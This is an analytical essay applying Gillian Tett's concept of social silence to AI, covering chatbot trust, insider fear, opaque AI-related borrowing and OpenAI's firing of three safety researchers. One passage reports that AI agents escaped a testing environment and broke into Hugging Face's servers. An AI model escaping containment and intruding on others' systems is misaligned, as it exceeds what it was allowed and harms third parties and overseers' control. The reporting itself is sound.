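Tett's recent work on AI is more hopeful than her writing ten years earlier about software that pushed people out of work. In her January Financial Times column *For all our fear of AI dystopia*, Tett (2024) suggested that the technology might help to level up society. She cited a paper by the economist David Autor on why so many jobs still exist despite automation. But in her Newnham College lecture that May, she still warned that a small and homogeneous group was developing the new technologies, as had happened in finance.

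Her main subject since then has been trust. In July 2025 she appeared on PBS's *AI and the Trust Revolution* with Yasmin Green, the chief executive of Jigsaw, to discuss an essay they had written for *Foreign Affairs*. The presenter introduced AI as a topic "everyone is talking about", three years after Tett had said most people were ignoring it.

Tett and Green think trust has moved, although people often say it has collapsed. In small communities, people trust those they know face to face. Larger societies also need trust in leaders and institutions, because nobody can know everyone. The internet then made it normal to get into a stranger's car or rent a stranger's home through a platform. Tett and Green call this distributed trust. Chatbots change trust again because they reply, are available at any hour and offer a private conversation suited to one person. Tett said that AI can act as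 a master who gives orders, as a mate, as a mirror or as a moderator between people.

Neither of them mentioned social silence, but the approach is similar. In the abstract for a lecture at the Santa Fe Institute (2025), Tett argued that trust looks surprisingly strong if one studies how people behave instead of what they say. She had used much the same method in 2004, when she compared where bankers were busy with what newspapers covered. This time, she thinks people are overlooking something that is partly good news. She called the newest stage of trust "Trust 4.0", and OxTalks lists a talk she gave on the subject at Oxford that November.

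In the PBS discussion, Green described an experiment in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere had people explain to a chatbot why they believed a conspiracy theory. The chatbot replied to their particular reasons. After two or three exchanges, their belief was about 20 per cent weaker on average, and the effect lasted for months. Green thought it worked because people regarded the chatbot as neutral, whereas they suspect other people of having an agenda. Jigsaw had also used language models to work out what residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, wanted for their fast-growing town. The residents made thousands of policy proposals, and more than half had almost universal support.

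Tett acknowledged the dangers, including misinformation and the abuse of trust, but suggested that chatbots may be more neutral than people realise. The experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people who believe it is neutral, but it doesn't establish how neutral chatbots are. A company that wanted to spread a conspiracy theory might be able to exploit people's belief that a chatbot is neutral.

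Tett usually asks who benefits from what people leave unsaid. Google is an obvious candidate here because it makes chatbots and gains if people trust them. Green's position at Google is public, and the argument may still be right. But Tett's co-author was one of the technology executives she had wanted anthropologists to study as a tribe.

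## How well the idea fits AI

Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins applied social silence to AI in August 2022, in an article for the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs. Many people working in AI had told them privately about worries they wouldn't repeat in public. This reminded Kaspersen and Leins of the bankers who sent anonymous emails to Tett's team before the crash.

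### Fear instead of boredom

The two silences have different causes. Kaspersen and Leins think AI insiders keep quiet because they expect their employers to silence, sideline or fire them. Their main example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote a paper on the hazards of training language models on huge datasets. In their account, Google fired her over the paper and her complaints about biased training data (Google maintained that she had resigned). They also quote Missy Cummings, a critic of autonomous vehicles, who spoke about the risk of online trolling and called being able to speak truth to power "a luxury".

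Kaspersen and Leins also write that some people suggest those who benefit most from current arrangements are "carefully engineering" a silence about the failings of algorithms. Their best support is Meredith Whittaker's argument that big technology companies largely decide what AI research gets done because they dominate both universities and the panels that advise governments. This is good evidence that the companies have influence, but money can steer researchers away from a subject without anyone planning a silence, and Kaspersen and Leins leave open whether anyone planned this one.

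In Tett's account of derivatives, most outsiders ignored the subject because it was dull, and most insiders saw only their own part of it. A few frightened bankers play a minor part in her account, whereas Kaspersen and Leins focus on frightened insiders.

The difference matters most for remedies. An editor who finds credit derivatives dull needs a reporter who can explain them. In the interview with Booth, Tett recommended "silo busters", people who can see how the parts of a company fit together and translate between the company and the outside world. Such people could help where nobody has noticed a problem. They would do little for an engineer who has noticed one but is afraid of being fired for mentioning it, and the company could fire the silo buster too.

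Kaspersen and Leins therefore want changes that would make dissent safer. They propose professional standards for computer scientists, like the licences and codes of conduct that bind doctors and lawyers. They also like the idea of a research centre, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, where people could disagree openly even if it hurt a company's valuation. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, a group of current and former employees of the two companies asked in 2024 for a more direct remedy, protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Such protection might have encouraged Tett's anonymous bankers to sign their names, but it wouldn't have made editors more interested in CDOs.

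A second essay, which the Genetic Literacy Project reposted in February 2023, used the phrase for a question that its author thought people neglected: who wins and who loses as AI spreads through the economy. The essay defined social silences as matters that people consider taboo or don't discuss openly. This definition omits boredom, as Kaspersen and Leins's article largely does, although Tett relied heavily on boredom to explain the 2008 financial crisis.

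### Is anyone silent about AI?

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone is silent about AI in 2026, and credit derivatives never got this much attention before the crash. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and posted a resignation letter warning about where the technology was heading. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a House Democrat said lawmakers should "act with urgency". The following month Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council alongside representatives of some of the biggest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher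 Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Tett's remark in early 2022 that outsiders found AI dull was out of date within a year or so, largely because a popular chatbot got people talking about it. Bourdieu would have expected a crisis to start that conversation, and Tett might have hoped that an anthropologist would.

The best reply is that a widely discussed topic can have parts that people rarely discuss. Finance was widely discussed in 2006 too, but newspapers mostly wrote about shares. This is fair, but it makes the idea almost impossible to refute, because every subject has some neglected part. Anyone who claims that part of AI is rarely discussed should be able to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

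Press coverage is the simplest evidence of whether part of AI is a social silence. Someone could repeat Tett's search of a newspaper database, this time using plain descriptions as well as jargon, and compare the number of articles with the number on a subject of similar size. If the supposedly quiet part of AI got as many articles, the claim that it is a social silence would fail.

Company disclosures are another kind of evidence, but they are easier to misread. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The press covered this heavily, but members of Congress complained in the *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from Representative Casar's office that the company hadn't released the relevant logs. Because they had noticed the gap and asked about it, the missing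 logs are an example of secrecy rather than social silence in Tett's sense, which would mean that hardly anyone thought to ask.

Regulators' own data can also help, because if they can't add up the risks across companies, they may not know which questions to ask. Regulators had this problem with AIG before 2008, and it is relevant to how companies are now paying for AI.

### AI's debts

The next two cases are not Tett's, but they are close enough to her subject to test the idea. The first is the borrowing behind the AI boom. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that this was tying the financial system together more closely, making trouble in one area more likely to spread to another.

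Much of the opacity comes from special purpose vehicles. A technology company that needs a data centre can have one of these separate legal entities borrow the money and own the building. The company then promises to lease the building, or guarantees the debt. Because the loan belongs to the vehicle, the company's balance sheet may not show everything the company has promised to pay. "Circular" usually refers to deals such as a chipmaker investing in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips.

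Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expected the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

Parts of this look much like the derivatives market. Before 2007, banks also moved debts into separate vehicles, and AIG gave guarantees that seemed to cost almost nothing until borrowers defaulted. The chance that a hyperscaler will have to pay out on a guarantee may look just as remote while investors expect AI revenues to keep growing. The Bank thought these commitments could come under strain if expectations fell.

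The big difference is that the Bank of England said all this openly, and more than once. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned in December 2025 about deeper links between AI firms and credit markets. The Bank again raised AI companies' "increasingly complex and opaque debt" in July 2026, in the words of Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*.

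Social silence can persist even when officials warn openly about a risk. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements voiced doubts before 2007 but lacked an audience that would act. The Bank of England's concerns about AI have reached a wider public, however. The BBC covered them in *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, whereas nearly all the articles on CDOs before the crash appeared in the specialist press.

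Two stories don't show how much coverage the details get, and they may still get much less than the warning. The week before the November report, companies on the Nasdaq, the American stock exchange where many technology firms list, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Anyone with a phone could follow that loss, but it took a central bank to estimate the hyperscalers' commitments, which came to a similar figure. Reporters probably still find it easier to write about share prices than about leases and guarantees, for the same reasons Tett gave in the 2000s.

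The Bank of England is also still collecting information. Its *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* describes an exercise, intended partly to "fill data gaps", that tests how private equity funds, private lenders, banks and insurers would affect one another under stress. The exercise covers private markets as a whole, but it matters for AI because the Bank expects AI companies to borrow more from private lenders in 2027.

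AI financing therefore seems opaque, but not a case of social silence. Regulators and reporters are examining it but can't see all of it, so clearer accounts would probably help more than another campaign to raise interest. The financing may also turn out fine. The Bank judged that the British financial system had been resilient so far, and many of these data centres could earn back what they cost.

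### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The second case concerns fear. In October 2026 news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that OpenAI had let examine its internal records of the incident.

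The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for their work on safety. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said the only reason he was given, without details or anything in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, but that she had once needed this access for work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it.

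OpenAI disputes this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

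OpenAI hasn't said exactly what each researcher did, perhaps for good reasons, so an outsider can't tell who is right. But the effect on other employees depends less on what happened than on what they think happened. If they don't know which conversation got a colleague fired, the cautious choice is to talk to outsiders less. The researchers said they feared that the company's statements about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement, which could be true even if OpenAI had sound reasons for firing them.

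The case supports Kaspersen and Leins better than it supports Tett, because nobody involved found the subject dull. Korbak linked the company with outside evaluators, which is something close to the job of Tett's silo buster. Tett had warned that companies trying to save money often cut such people first, but neither side claims that saving money was OpenAI's reason.

Fear hasn't silenced everyone. According to NPR, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. But signing a letter about the whole industry with a thousand others is probably much safer than telling an evaluator what is in one's own employer's records. If fear is creating a silence in AI, that silence is more likely to cover particular incidents and documents than the general danger, which insiders discuss all the time. Such a silence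 is hard to measure because the people who keep quiet don't appear in any count. Coxon spoke out as he resigned, and the three researchers did so after OpenAI had fired them.

### Choosing silences before the disaster

Both cases are still unresolved, which makes them a harder test than 2008. Once a disaster has happened, anyone can find a subject that people should have discussed. Suppose newspapers neglect 500 subjects, and ten of them lead to disasters. Someone who studies only those ten will find a silence behind each disaster and may conclude that silence is a reliable warning, but predicting a disaster for all 500 subjects would be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

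Tett has a better defence against the charge of hindsight than most people who explain a crisis, because she spoke up before it. According to Caliskan, she gave a public warning at Davos in 2007, and few people there took her very seriously. CounterPunch adds that many bankers publicly ridiculed her work. But hers is only one case, and people know about it because she proved right, while reporters whose concerns about neglected markets proved unfounded get no attention.

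Tett's success with credit also doesn't show that silence alone predicts trouble. Credit stood out on her 2004 map because it was profitable and growing fast as well as neglected. A small, stable market with equally little coverage wouldn't have stood out.

Her 2010 list of neglected areas is a slightly better test, because she wrote it in advance. Two of its entries later ran into trouble, though neither episode was nearly as severe as the 2008 crisis. In September 2019 the Federal Reserve had to lend heavily after interest rates jumped in the American repo market. In September 2022 the Bank of England had to buy government bonds because British pension funds were selling them in a hurry. That is a respectable record, but something was likely to go wrong over a decade in such enormous parts of the financial system, and Tett hadn't said when or how.

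Silence about a market suggests that fewer people have checked it. If two markets are equally large and fast-growing, the one nobody writes about is more likely to contain an uncaught mistake. That is a reason to look there first, and looking can take few resources. Tett began with a memo and some conferences. In AI, silence might be a reason for a reporter to examine the leases behind a data centre, but it couldn't show whether the borrower will pay.

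### Does Tett have silences of her own?

Two of Tett's critics looked for social silences in her own work. One was Brian McKenna, the anthropologist who wrote the 2011 CounterPunch article. He admired *Fool's Gold* but called capitalism the "elephant in the room". He pointed out that the book never uses the word "neoliberalism", never mentions Marx and has no general theory of why capitalism produces crises. He also thought an ethnography of the Financial Times would be illuminating.

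The absence of certain words is weak evidence, since a book can describe greed, bonuses and lobbying without citing Marx. McKenna makes a stronger point when he says that journalists depend on powerful sources and may soften a story to keep their access. Tett got much of her material by going where bankers went.

Booth asked in 2014 whether capitalist companies could ever escape a built-in moral blindness. Tett agreed that the pursuit of profit tends to give employees tunnel vision. She wanted to keep some of the profit motive, for the sake of competition and dynamism, but hold it "in check with oversight". She also wanted companies to pay for the harm they cause others, and markets to have visible prices and open access. She admired Adam Smith's version of capitalism, in which owners kept real control of their firms and people shared a wider sense of ethics.

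Booth wasn't satisfied, noting that in the mines of Smith's day, children of seven or ten dragged tubs of coal for a pittance. Tett cited the growing interest in corporate social responsibility but conceded that it was still often "window-dressing". Booth presumed this was because the companies' overriding commitment was still to profit.

Tett's reply is reasonable as a policy, but it doesn't fully answer him, because companies have a reason to resist the oversight meant to restrain them. Banks did so before 2008, if Shalizi is right about how hard they lobbied to keep derivatives unregulated. In AI, at least, people do discuss the profit motive. Balesni said OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

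Tett's other reply came in 2022, when Caliskan asked whether *Anthro-Vision* would simply help capitalists make more money. The question raised a suspicion much like McKenna's. Tett said she knew many people might see her as a sell-out, and that nobody can communicate what they think about the world "without some kind of a compromise with it".

She is probably right that a columnist who blamed capitalism every week would lose the bankers and executives who most need to hear about silos. But those readers also benefit from what she leaves out. They are more comfortable if the lesson of the crash is to talk to other departments than if it is to question how they make their money.
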